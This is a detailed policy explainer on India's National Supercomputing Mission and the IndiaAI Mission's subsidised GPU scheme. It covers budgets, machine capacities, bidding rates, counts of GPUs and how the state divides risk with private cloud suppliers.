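# India's National Supercomputing Mission and the IndiaAI Mission's Compute Pillar

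## The state's own supercomputers: the National Supercomputing Mission

The Indian government began the National Supercomputing Mission (NSM) in 2015. The mission builds state-owned supercomputers and places them in universities and public laboratories, mainly for scientific research. The IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, works mostly through the market, and its compute pillar, one of seven parts, subsidises researchers, startups and public bodies that rent AI processors from private cloud companies.

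Indian budgets are stated in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so ₹10,372 crore is about 104 billion rupees. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many calculations in parallel and is the main hardware for training and running AI models. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, and suppliers use this unit to price and allot AI computing.

Supercomputer speed is usually measured in petaflops (PF). A petaflop is 10^15 calculations a second, a teraflop (TF) is a thousandth of that, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. By convention, figures for scientific machines refer to double precision, meaning arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. AI petaflops count calculations at the lower precision that AI models tolerate. Chips can do far more of these each second, so a machine's AI figure is much larger. Peak speed is the theoretical maximum of the chips. Measured speed is what the machine reaches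 on Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the world's fastest supercomputers in the twice-yearly TOP500 list.

### Money and management

The NSM started in April 2015 with a budget of ₹4,500 crore over seven years, according to *National Supercomputing Mission* (2024), a written answer by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology jointly steer the mission. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in Pune and the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru carry it out. C-DAC, a state research organisation, designs and runs most of the machines. The seven years ended in 2022, but the government extended the mission, eventually to 31 December 2025, according to MeitY's *National Supercomputing Mission Powers India's Research Ecosystem with 37 Systems* (2025).

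Spending ran well behind the budget. Rediff's *Govt Spends Rs 1,218 Cr on Supercomputing Mission* reported that the government had spent ₹1,218 crore by December 2023, or 27 per cent of the ₹4,500 crore outlay after more than eight years. An April 2025 backgrounder from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), *National Supercomputing Mission* (2025), listed ₹1,874 crore as "allocated / utilized". In December 2025, the defence magazine India Strategic wrote that the mission had used the whole outlay. That is hard to believe, because the mission would have had to spend more than ₹2,600 crore in eight months. India Budget's *Notes on Demands for Grants, 2025-2026* shows that the Department of Science and Technology budgeted ₹265 crore for the mission for the full year, though MeitY contributes separately.

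The machines themselves are fairly cheap. Three that the Prime Minister opened in September 2024 cost around ₹130 crore in total, according to PMIndia's *Inaugurates High-Performance Computing (HPC) system tailored for weather and climate research*. Their combined capacity is 4.8 petaflops, so they cost about ₹27 crore per petaflop.

### From assembling to designing

The mission first planned to buy its supercomputers, but switched on its technical committee's advice to what the Department of Science and Technology calls a "buy to build" approach. This approach has three phases. In the first, the mission installed six machines and had a good part of their components assembled in India. The earliest, an 838-teraflop system called PARAM Shivay, went to the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Varanasi in 2019. The second phase moved towards manufacturing, added a software stack written in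 India and raised the Indian share of the value to 40 per cent. The third aims at Indian design and manufacture of the key components, and at one large national facility.

The main product of this effort is the Rudra server. C-DAC designed it, and two Indian manufacturers, VVDN Technologies and Kaynes Technologies, build it. Supercomputers made from these servers are called PARAM Rudra. According to the Department of Science and Technology's *Indigenous Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Specific Supercomputers* (2025), a statement to the Lok Sabha, C-DAC had put 6,000 of the servers into service by December 2025 and had another 1,500 in production. C-DAC has also developed liquid cooling and an interconnect called Trinetra, the network that lets servers exchange data while they share a job. A 100-gigabit-per-second version links the servers of a 1 PF pilot machine in Pune. C-DAC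 planned a 200-gigabit version for a 20 PF machine in Bengaluru, the future national facility.

The processors remain foreign. In the same answer, the department names Intel, AMD and Nvidia as the suppliers of the chips inside the Rudra servers. MeitY's description of PARAM Rudra systems as "designed, developed and manufactured entirely within the country" therefore fits the boards and the assembly but not the chips. The systems also use imported software and networking. C-DAC installed two PARAM Rudra machines in Bengaluru in 2026. TOP500 lists the larger with Intel Xeon processors, Nvidia A100 GPUs, and Nvidia's compiler and mathematical library, and the smaller with Intel's processors, compiler and library. Both entries list InfiniBand as the network, and neither mentions Trinetra.

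### The jump of 2026

For most of its history, the mission grew by a few petaflops (PF) a year. In December 2025 it had 37 systems with about 39 PF in total, and ten more systems were on the way. By September 2026 it had 40 systems and 68 PF, according to IANS's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). The three additional systems added about 29 PF, roughly three quarters of what the first 37 had supplied since 2017. Most of this increase appears to have come between January and June 2026. In January the mission's director, Hemant Darbari, gave the total as 38 systems and 44 PF, according to IANS's *PARAM Rudra supercomputer inaugurated at IIT Bombay*. *National Supercomputing Mission* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk in June, lists 39 systems and over 67 PF.

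| Date | Systems | Combined capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 33 | 32 PF | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| March 2025 | 34 | 35 PF | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| August 2025 | 37 | 40 PF | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| December 2025 | 37 | about 39 PF | Department of Science and Technology |
| January 2026 | 38 | 44 PF | IANS |
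| June 2026 | 39 | over 67 PF | *National Supercomputing Mission* |
| September 2026 | 40 | 68 PF | IANS |

On these figures, a single system added about 23 PF between January and June, and only the national facility is close to that size. In January, ThePrint described the 20 PF Bengaluru machine as still under construction. TOP500's June list included two new C-DAC machines in Bengaluru with peaks of 10.35 and 7.55 PF, or 17.9 PF combined, and together they reached 11.5 PF on the benchmark. TOP500 does not identify them as the national facility, but they are very probably all or most of it, listed in two parts, one with GPUs and one without. If so, the hardware was working by June 2026, though a benchmark run does not prove that researchers had access.

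About 11 PF of the year's increase came from outside those two machines, and its source is less clear. Darbari attributed the January total to adding a machine at IIT Bombay, but the December list already included that machine, at 3 PF. Another possible source is Param Pragya, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened at IIT Delhi's Sonipat campus on 8 August (ANI, *PM Modi Opens Param Pragya AI Facility at IIT Delhi*, 2026). Siva Subramanian's newspaper column *Param Pragya* (2026) places it under the NSM. It may be the fortieth system, but the combined total rose by no more than one petaflop between June and September.

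Even with the jump, the mission is behind schedule. In April 2025 MeitY still expected to add about 45 PF within the 2024-25 financial year, and OpenGov Asia reported an older plan for a grid of more than 70 facilities. According to the June abstract, nine more systems with over 55 PF are in progress and would bring the total to around 120 PF.

### What the machines are for

Most of the 37 machines on the list the department gave parliament in December 2025 are modest. Eleven exceed 1 PF. Twelve fall between 500 TF and 1 PF, including ten at 838 TF, the median for the list. The fourteen smallest total 1.35 PF, less than the 1.66 PF machine at IIT Kanpur, and five of them are 52 TF systems at C-DAC and four IITs. The world's fastest computer in June 2026, China's LineShine, had a measured performance of 2,198 PF according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), more than thirty times the peak of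 the entire Indian mission.

The mission set out to bring supercomputing to many institutions, including some in smaller cities. The machines belong to IITs, science institutes and specialised laboratories, such as a radio astronomy centre in Pune and an agricultural biotechnology institute in Mohali. Their installed software is used for weather and climate modelling, fluid dynamics, bioinformatics and materials science. Researchers elsewhere connect through the National Knowledge Network, the government's high-speed link between universities and laboratories. Some hosts charge a small fee. According to Siva Subramanian, the S. N. Bose centre in Kolkata charges 70 paisa per GPU per minute, or ₹42 per GPU-hour.

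The Department of Science and Technology counted more than 14,000 users from over 260 institutes by the end of November 2025, and nearly 12.9 million completed jobs. Three months earlier, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had counted over 10,000 researchers, including more than 1,700 doctoral students, and credited the machines with over 1,500 published papers. The ministry also said that most systems ran at above 85 per cent of capacity, and many at above 95 per cent. DT Next's *Param Shakti* put utilisation at over 80 per cent at IIT Madras, where a 3.1 PF machine had been running since May 2025.

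The ministry does not define utilisation. It normally means the share of processor time that jobs occupy, which is a poor measure of how well those jobs use the hardware. Still, figures this high indicate real demand. With the machines this busy, a group that needed hundreds of GPUs for months to train a large AI model would have to displace scientists whose jobs already fill them.

### Two kinds of petaflop

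Only two machines in the December list have a separate AI figure. PARAM Siddhi-AI, which C-DAC has run in Pune since 2020, is listed at 6.5 PF and 210 AI PF. A 2024 machine at the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, is listed at 1.3 PF and 50 AI PF.

Siddhi-AI's two performance figures are for the same hardware. According to Rediff, the machine has 42 computing nodes. Each is an Nvidia DGX A100, a server with eight A100 GPUs, which makes 336 GPUs in total. Nvidia rates the A100 at up to 19.5 TF in double precision, or about 6.5 PF for all 336. For 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's highest rating is 624 TF per GPU, or 210 PF in total. That rating assumes that the software can skip half the entries in a matrix because they are zero. Without that shortcut, the total falls to 105 AI PF.

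In double precision, Siddhi-AI, a machine from 2020, has less than a tenth of the mission's total capacity of 68 petaflops. Its rating of 210 AI petaflops makes it look three times the size of the whole fleet if the two figures are compared directly. AI petaflops also can't be converted to double-precision petaflops at a fixed rate, because the ratio is 32 to 1 for Siddhi-AI and 38 to 1 for the machine at the National Informatics Centre.

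Even the double-precision figure is uncertain. TOP500's *Center for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC)* lists Siddhi-AI with a peak of 5.27 PF and a measured speed of 4.62 PF. The lower peak may explain why the parliamentary list's entries add up to 40.3 PF although the stated total is about 39. Replacing 6.5 with 5.27 brings the sum to 39.1 PF.

### Who paid for AIRAWAT

AIRAWAT (AI Research, Analytics and Knowledge Dissemination Platform), India's best-known public AI machine, is missing from the NSM's list. It is also at C-DAC in Pune, and it ranked 75th in the TOP500 in June 2023. Deccan Herald credits it to both the NSM and the national AI programme. OpenGov Asia's more detailed account, which follows an official press release, says MeitY funded it as a 200 AI PF "proof of concept" under its National Programme on AI, and C-DAC built it. Its absence from the NSM's list also suggests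 that it belongs to the AI programme rather than the NSM.

The confusion arose because C-DAC joined the new machine to Siddhi-AI, which does belong to the NSM, and the combined system was ranked 75th. The combined system has 410 AI PF, with a double-precision peak of 13 PF and a measured 8.5 PF. So the NSM supplied roughly half of its AI capacity. Academic and startup users can apply to C-DAC for time on it at subsidised rates, with some initial credit, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science.

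MeitY planned to expand AIRAWAT to 790 AI petaflops in one version of the plan and 1,000 in another. TOP500's records show no increase in the machine's size since 2023, and the highest-ranked system at C-DAC in Pune had fallen from 75th place to 211th by June 2026. By then the government had turned to private clouds for most of its new AI capacity.

### The unapproved successor

The government wants a second mission, NSM 2.0, with much larger machines and an Indian processor. In December 2025 the Department of Science and Technology told parliament that a roadmap was being prepared and that it was considering a home-grown processor with industry partners. Two weeks later, India Strategic reported plans for machines of 100, 200 and 500 PF from 2027, and a total of two exaflops by about 2030. Its headline announced a launch, but its text calls the plan a draft proposal. The magazine says this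 could put India among the top four or five supercomputing nations, which looks optimistic because LineShine alone already exceeds two exaflops.

The launch took place at a conference, and the funding still needed Cabinet approval. Six months later, the abstract of the June 2026 talk described NSM 2.0 as "being planned", so the Cabinet had evidently not approved it by then. There has been no sign of approval since.

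The first mission's last known extension ended on 31 December 2025, yet C-DAC kept commissioning machines through 2026, and in October the government still described the mission as current. The 2025-26 budget covered spending until the end of March, but a budget line does not extend a mission's term. It is unclear under what formal authority the work has continued since January 2026.

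## Why the IndiaAI Mission turned to private clouds

In October 2023 a group of experts advised the Indian government to set up a national network of AI computing centres. Less than a year later, the government asked cloud companies to rent out GPUs at a subsidised price instead. Its main stated reason for working with private companies was speed.

### The 2023 plan

Computing capacity was scarce and expensive in India, and many companies were renting it abroad. Startups and technology executives had been asking the government to invest in it. In early October 2023, officials were considering a cluster of 25,000 GPUs at a cost of ₹8,000-10,000 crore, according to IndBiz's *Govt considering proposal to set up 25K GPUs* (2023). That is ₹32-40 lakh per GPU. The cluster was to be a public-private partnership, and an official said the government would hold a tender for companies to set up the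 GPUs.

On 13 October Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, released the proposals of seven expert groups, according to Telangana Today's *AI working groups recommend setting up 24,500 GPUs of compute infra* (2023). Hemant Darbari, a former head of C-DAC who now directs the NSM, chaired the group on computing. Most of its other members came from technology companies, including Intel and Oracle. In the report, published by IndiaAI, the group proposed 24,500 GPUs at 17 centres. Some would train new models, and others would run finished models for users (inference).

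| Tier | Centres | Training GPUs | Inference GPUs | AI exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | 1 | 10,000 | none | 40 |
| Mid-range | 4 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 20.8 |
| Edge | 12 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 19.2 |
| Total | 17 | 14,500 | 10,000 | 80 |

These figures imply 4 AI petaflops per training GPU, which is a generous count. It matches the peak rating of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, for calculations that use 8-bit numbers and the same zero-skipping shortcut as Siddhi-AI's rating.

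The summary at the front of the same report describes a much smaller system, with 3,000 AI petaflops at five locations, 2,500 for inference and 500 for edge computing. The total is 6 exaflops, compared with 80 in the detailed chapter. At 4 AI petaflops per GPU, 3,000 AI petaflops would take only 750 GPUs, the number the group wanted for training at a single mid-range centre. Telangana Today's story included both versions, although they can't be reconciled.

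The group recommended public-private partnerships but did not specify who should be the owner or operator. It discussed a "sovereign cloud", which it defined as one owned, managed and operated within a country's legal jurisdiction. A private company's cloud in India could meet that definition. The group also suggested using cloud services to reduce upfront spending on hardware, which is close to what the government eventually did.

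### From building to renting

On 23 January 2024 Chandrasekhar said that MeitY would ask the Cabinet to approve an AI programme of more than ₹10,000 crore, according to Rediff's *India AI Programme*. Deccan Chronicle's *Union Govt Seeks Cabinet Approval for Rs 10,000 Cr India AI Program* reported him as saying that companies' data centres would hold some of the computing capacity and those of the state-run C-DAC would hold the rest.

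The Cabinet approved the mission in March. Computing received ₹4,563 crore over five years, or 44 per cent of the total, according to Organiser's *Government accelerates IndiaAI GPU access portal as DeepSeek challenges AI compute norms* (2025). The target was at least 10,000 GPUs. The OECD lists the IndiaAI division of the Digital India Corporation, a company that MeitY set up, as the body in charge. The compute budget was about half of what officials had expected 25,000 GPUs to cost. That would fit a plan for the state and companies to split the cost equally, although the mission's target was much lower.

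In May 2024 S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary and most senior civil servant, told an industry meeting that the government would pay up to about 50 per cent of the cost of creating AI computing infrastructure, according to Rediff's *Govt to Fund AI Compute Infrastructure*. He mentioned two ways of doing this. One was viability gap funding, a government grant towards the capital cost of a private project that would otherwise be unprofitable. The other was a voucher that would cover part of a user's bill. MeitY wanted the GPUs to be available by March 2026.

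By September the ministry had chosen vouchers for its first tender. In Rediff's *India's AI Mission*, Krishnan said the tender was addressed to "people who have already created AI compute capacity". Viability gap funding might come later, depending on how much capacity companies built without it. He no longer mentioned C-DAC's data centres as a place to house the mission's GPUs. By Krishnan's account, the government was paying for time on companies' machines, though Entrepreneur India described the tender as a purchase of 1,000 GPUs.

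In mid-2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs they had offered, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Yotta Data Services, the largest supplier, had installed about half of its share. Jio Platforms was still buying its GPUs, and CtrlS Datacenters had shown purchase orders but had not confirmed any installation. So the voucher scheme also led companies to order new hardware, without a capital grant from the state.

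### Who pays and who bears the risk

The funding model determines who loses money if demand falls short. Suppose a GPU cluster costs ₹100 crore and the state is willing to pay half.

| | State ownership | Viability gap funding | Usage subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays before the first job runs | The state pays ₹100 crore | The state and the company pay ₹50 crore each | The company pays ₹100 crore |
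| Who owns the hardware | The state | The company | The company |
| Who loses if the machines stand idle | The state | Both, on their own shares | The company |

Under a usage subsidy, the state pays half the bill for each GPU-hour an approved user uses. If nobody uses the cluster, the state pays nothing. The company that builds the cluster has to raise all the money itself, so it will invest only if it expects enough customers, subsidised or not. It can also limit its risk by selling time to customers outside the scheme.

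A capital grant gives the government more influence over what companies build. For instance, it can require companies that take the money to build a single large cluster or to reserve a share of capacity for several years. But the government has to commit the money before it knows how many users there will be, and it may not get the money back.

State ownership leaves all of this risk with the government. The risk has been small so far for the NSM because most of its machines are busy. The government also has to replace the hardware when it goes out of date, even if it has been in constant use.

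### Two programmes with overlapping users

Krishnan said the two programmes would serve different users. In May 2024 he described the NSM as independent capacity "for the government's own use", in Rediff's paraphrase, and said MeitY would set up the IndiaAI GPUs separately. In September he said the NSM would mainly meet public-sector requirements, while the subsidised GPUs were for "innovators, startups and MSMEs [micro, small and medium enterprises] and academic institutions".

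This division was never strict, because academics fall on both sides of it. Most institutions that host NSM machines are public, so they could count as part of the public sector, but their researchers would still qualify for IndiaAI's GPUs as academics.

Government bodies also use both programmes. Entrepreneur India listed public-sector agencies among the intended users of the first IndiaAI tender. By May 2025, Yotta had received 200 H100s for Bhashini, MeitY's own language-translation programme. AIRAWAT, meanwhile, is open to startups.

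The programmes differ more in the work they support than in who uses them. The NSM mainly serves science, though IANS reports that the government now lists AI among its uses. The IndiaAI Mission mainly supplies GPUs for AI. A university group might use an NSM machine to model the monsoon and rent IndiaAI GPUs to train a language model.

### A state machine for Delhi

In August 2026 the government told the Lok Sabha that the IndiaAI Mission had since ordered a "High-Performance AI Compute System" of around 1.1 exaflops, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The system will be housed in a government data centre, the National Informatics Centre's facility at Shastri Park in Delhi. ANI's account does not include the supplier, cost, delivery date or intended users.

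It does not give the precision either, but the figure almost certainly refers to AI calculations. At double precision, 1.1 exaflops would be 16 times the combined capacity of the NSM's 40 machines and half the measured speed of the world's fastest supercomputer. At AI precision, the system would need only about 1,100 GPUs if each supplies about 1 AI petaflop, or 275 on the expert group's more generous count of 4 AI petaflops each.

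Even so, it would be a large step up from the centre's existing NSM machine, which has a capacity of 50 AI petaflops. The centre serves the government, so the new machine is probably meant for government work. That would fit Krishnan's view that the state should have its own capacity, although he had assigned the job of providing it to the NSM.

### How far the market outgrew the state's machines

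On 30 January 2025 the government announced that the first round of bidding had made more than 18,000 GPUs available, including 12,896 H100s, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Nvidia states a peak of about 1 AI petaflop per H100 with 16-bit numbers, for a total of about 12,900 AI petaflops. On these figures, the H100s had 31 times the capacity of the state's main AI machines, AIRAWAT and Siddhi-AI, which have a combined rating of 410 AI petaflops.

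The real gap was probably about twice as wide, because the rating of 410 very likely includes the zero-skipping shortcut for both state systems, while the H100 figure does not include it. Without the shortcut, the two state systems total about 205 AI petaflops, and the H100s have 63 times as much.

This comparison is of total capacity, but the H100s are spread over several companies' sites and do not form one machine. GPUs that train a model together have to exchange data constantly over a very fast network, so a developer can't simply combine GPUs from different companies. For this reason, the expert group had wanted 10,000 GPUs in a single cluster. It listed the training of PaLM 2, a language model Google released in 2023, at 85,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is one petaflop sustained for a day). A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at a third of its peak speed would finish that training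 in under four weeks.

Some of the GPU blocks companies supplied are still large. By May 2025, Yotta had received 4,096 H100s for a single model developer and was installing them in Navi Mumbai. Those GPUs have about ten times the combined rating of AIRAWAT and Siddhi-AI.

### The arguments for each model

Krishnan argued that private partners could make capacity available quickly. At the start of 2024, buyers were waiting 12 to 18 months for Nvidia's GPUs, according to industry estimates in Deccan Chronicle, and a new state project would have faced the same wait. Indian cloud companies were already expanding. In *Open for AI*, Vishal Dhupar of Nvidia, which profits from GPU orders, wrote that these companies and other Indian providers would add tens of thousands of its Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100.

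The results mostly support Krishnan. Companies had installed more than 17,000 GPUs within about 15 months of the Cabinet's approval, passing the target of 10,000 well before March 2026. Over a similar period, AIRAWAT received none of the expansion that MeitY had planned. The slow deliveries at Jio and CtrlS suggest that private companies also had to wait for GPUs, but the state did not have to pay for those that had not arrived.

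Private ownership also spares the state from holding hardware that soon goes out of date. The newspaper columnist Nishant Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, pointed out that GPUs are outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. Companies own the mission's GPUs, so they bear the loss in value first, but Sahdev criticised the mission as if the government had bought them. His other objection is harder to answer. He argued that computing gets cheaper every year without any help from India, so a subsidy mostly makes it affordable a few years sooner, and the money would do more good if spent on data in Indian languages.

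PIB, the government's press office, has defended the scheme by saying that it opens AI hardware to many users instead of a few corporations. This is a good argument for subsidising access but not for private ownership, because a state-owned cluster could offer time at the same price.

Advocates of public capacity are usually concerned with control. Experts cited by IndBiz in 2023 said that a national cluster would protect the sovereignty of Indian data, since many companies were relying on clouds abroad. Private data centres in India can meet much of this concern, and the first tender took account of where suppliers would store data. They offer less certainty about how much capacity India will have, because under a usage subsidy the total depends largely on how much companies think they can sell. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the target of 10,000 GPUs conservative, because Meta alone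 expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by 2025.

The state also has less assurance that GPUs will be available when Indian users need them. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the companies that had won IndiaAI bids were likely to offer capacity to foreign customers as well. These sales help suppliers use idle machines, but they could leave less capacity for Indian researchers and startups. The government could prevent this by owning the hardware or by paying companies to reserve part of theirs. Ownership would not guarantee that a machine is available, however, since the NSM's own systems are heavily used.

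## How the subsidised GPU market works

The IndiaAI Mission approves cloud companies as suppliers, uses their bids to set a price for each type of chip, and pays part of the bill for users whose projects it accepts. In October 2026 officials described a different arrangement, in which the government would buy GPU time years in advance and then look for users.

### Becoming a supplier

On 16 August 2024 the mission invited companies to apply for empanelment, which is approval to supply a government scheme on set terms but with no promise of orders. Nineteen companies applied. According to MeitY, 13 met the basic criteria and presented their offers to a technical committee, which passed 10. The ministry opened those 10 companies' price bids on 22 January 2025.

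Two of the ten, Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, belong to large business groups. The others were Yotta, E2E Networks, NxtGen, CtrlS, CMS Computers, Locuz, Orient Technologies and Vensysco. Most of the GPUs were Nvidia's: the H100, the newer H200, the older A100, and the smaller L40S and L4, which are better suited to running models than to training large ones. Bidders also offered AMD's MI300X and MI325X, Intel's Gaudi 2, and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips.

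Each company quoted hourly prices for use on demand and for contracts of one, six and twelve months. The lowest bid for a given type of chip is called the L1 rate. The lowest bidder joined the panel first, and the others could supply that type only if they matched its price. E2E, for example, bid lowest for a single H100 SXM, the version built for large training servers. Its price was ₹170 an hour on demand and ₹130 on a twelve-month contract. Approval lasts 36 months, and the two sides can agree to extend it by 12.

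The mission then invited new bids every quarter. Bidders had to match or undercut the existing L1 rates, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a written answer to the upper house of parliament. MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) records offers from seven companies in the second round, four of them new: Cyfuture, Ishan Infotech, Netmagic and Sify. By July 2026 the panel had 15 suppliers, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), although Business Standard still counted 14 in October.

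### What the bidding did to prices

The second round lowered most rates. These are the on-demand L1 rates for a single chip, in rupees per hour:

| Chip | January 2025 | May 2025 | May rate after a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | not offered | 323 | 194 |
| AMD MI300X | 210 | 168 | 101 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 170 | 153 | 92 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140 | 140 | 84 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 151 | 136 | 82 |
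| Nvidia L40S | 75 | 68 | 41 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 64 | 58 | 35 |
| Nvidia L4 | 50 | 45 | 27 |

Cyfuture set most of the new rates. Its bids for the H100, A100, L40S and Gaudi 2 were exactly 10 per cent below the old rates, and its MI300X bid was exactly 20 per cent below. It seems to have based its bids on the published prices rather than its own costs. Prices also don't follow performance closely, since the H200 is cheaper than the H100 it improves on.

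The rule works less well when few companies compete for a category. Vensysco's L1 rate for a server with eight 40 GB A100s was ₹3,176 an hour, while eight 80 GB A100s cost ₹1,087 and eight H100s cost ₹1,224. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) still listed the ₹3,176 rate in March 2026.

The average L1 rate in the first round was 42 per cent below market prices, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), but that figure depends on the market prices the ministry used. It put the market price of one H100 at ₹480 an hour and that of a server with eight at ₹11,208, or ₹1,401 per GPU. The L1 rate was ₹170 per GPU in both cases, so the discount was 65 per cent for the single GPU and 88 per cent for the server.

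Without a subsidy, time on the state's own machine, AIRAWAT, costs about ₹160 per GPU-hour, according to a brief from the Centre for Society and Policy. AIRAWAT uses A100s, which private suppliers offer for ₹136 per GPU-hour before any subsidy. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing in India and makes some of the chips on the mission's list, supported the project behind the brief.

### Applying for time

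Users apply through the IndiaAI Compute Portal, which opened on 6 March 2025, according to Northeast Herald's *Ashwini Vaishnaw launches AI Compute Portal, unveils plans for 27 AI labs* (2025). Researchers, students, startups, small businesses and government bodies are eligible. They register with a government digital identity, upload proof of their status, and then submit a project proposal with a list of the computing services they need.

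IndiaAI tells applicants that requests below 5,000 GPU-hours receive automatic approval. The Centre for Society and Policy, citing the mission's user policy, says this route covers only unsubsidised requests for up to 5,000 GPU-hours and 50 GPUs. Senior researchers qualify if they have at least 150 citations or an h-index of at least 5 (at least five papers with five or more citations each). Students and junior researchers need their institution's endorsement, and startups need clearance from a centre under MeitY's startup programme.

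Larger requests, and all requests for a subsidy, go to the Programme Monitoring and Evaluation Committee. It considers the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience. It then decides how much capacity to grant and what share of the cost to cover, up to 40 per cent. Companies that build foundation models receive a full subsidy under a separate arrangement.

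The committee takes applications from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its approvals on the 10th of the next month. The wait is about two weeks for an applicant who files on the 25th and about six weeks for one who misses that date by a day. Successful applicants must start within 30 days or lose the approval. They pay their share of the bill directly to the supplier.

Suppose a startup wants 64 high-end GPUs for 14 days:

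- 64 GPUs × 24 hours × 14 days = 21,504 GPU-hours.
- At ₹150 an hour, the average first-round rate for high-end GPUs, the bill is ₹32.3 lakh.
- The mission pays up to 40 per cent, or ₹12.9 lakh.
- The startup pays the remaining ₹19.4 lakh, or ₹90 per GPU-hour.

This job needs the committee's approval under every criterion. Even without a subsidy, the startup would reach the 5,000-hour limit in a little over three days.

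### What ₹65 an hour means

The government usually advertises a price of ₹65 an hour. The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) gives this price for more than 38,000 "high-end GPUs" and describes it as nearly a third of the global average.

The official figure of ₹65 is close to the average L1 rate after the maximum subsidy of 40 per cent. The first-round average for all GPUs, including the small ones, was ₹115.85, which the subsidy would reduce to about ₹70. A price of ₹65 implies an average of about ₹108 before the subsidy, which the cuts in the second round could explain. However, Business Standard still put the average at nearly ₹115 after three rounds, so the official figure may only be approximate.

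At the May 2025 rates, chips that can train a large model include the H100, which costs ₹92 an hour after the full subsidy, and the B200, which costs ₹194. A user whose project gets a smaller subsidy pays more.

### Offered, installed, allotted and used

Official statements and news reports often treat several different counts of GPUs as one. In March 2026 the government reported 38,231 "onboarded" GPUs, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). This figure counts the GPUs that suppliers have agreed to provide, whether or not they were running. The best available count of installed GPUs is over 17,000, from a June 2025 review meeting covered in Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

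| What the figure counts | Date | GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered by the ten qualified bidders | February 2025 | 18,693 | MeitY |
| Offered at L1 rates | March 2025 | 14,517 | MeitY |
| Empanelled after two rounds | May 2025 | 34,333 | MeitY |
| Installed | June 2025 | about 17,300 | Outlook Business |
| Allotted to users | November 2025 | 22,754 | Centre for Society and Policy |
| Empanelled | March 2026 | 38,231 | *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* |

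Much of the installed capacity was existing hardware. In February 2025 MeitY told parliament that 14,461 of the GPUs on offer were already running at the bidders' sites. If Outlook Business counted on the same basis, suppliers added fewer than 3,000 GPUs in the next four months. The first-round contracts gave them until 7 August to finish.

The number of GPUs allotted is about 60 per cent of the number empanelled, but the share in use may have been different. An allotment is a right to use a set number of GPUs for a set time, so a GPU that serves two projects in turn may be counted twice, and one that has been promised to a user may sit idle. The Centre for Society and Policy's figures for November 2025 add up to only 194 users, including 62 researchers and academic institutions, 55 startups and small businesses, and 42 government bodies.

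GPU-hours would be a better measure, but the official total is incomplete. By July 2026 the mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI, and the government repeated both figures in August. That averages about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, enough to run 55 GPUs for a month. Spread over all 38,231 GPUs, the total would run each one for only about ten days.

An estimate of use based on the total of 93.18 lakh GPU-hours would be misleading, because the total almost certainly leaves out most of the work on foundation models. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* gave the total subsidy as ₹1,325.87 crore in the spring of 2026. At ₹150 an hour, 93.18 lakh GPU-hours would cost only ₹140 crore, and even if every hour were on a B200 at ₹323, the bill would be about ₹300 crore. A subsidy can't be larger than the bill it helps to pay, so most of the money must be for hours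 outside the total. The project cost of one model builder, Sarvam AI, would alone cover about 145 lakh GPU-hours at the first-round rate for an H100.

The missing hours very probably belong to Sarvam and the other model builders. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, found that over 85 per cent of a compute subsidy of more than ₹1,100 crore went to these builders. It describes the money as disbursed, but much of it was probably only approved, since the entire mission spent ₹19 crore in 2024-25 and the government expected it to spend ₹800 crore in 2025-26.

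The 93.18 lakh hours are also what the mission approved, and users may have run fewer. A utilisation rate therefore can't be calculated from these figures, whether or not the model builders are counted.

### The October 2026 terms

A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." Suppliers had asked for permission to sell computing time abroad, and the government agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. They would charge foreign customers commercial rates, which are higher than the L1 rates.

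A second official described a larger change in the latest bidding round, which was for 10,000 new GPUs. The government would buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and give it to startups, researchers and other applicants as they came forward. The official said this would help suppliers attract investors.

Buying the time in advance would move the cost of idle GPUs from the suppliers to the government. The following illustration shows how large the commitment could be, assuming that the government buys every hour at about the average L1 rate:

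- 10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours a year × 5 years = 438 million GPU-hours.
- At ₹115 an hour, this costs about ₹5,040 crore.

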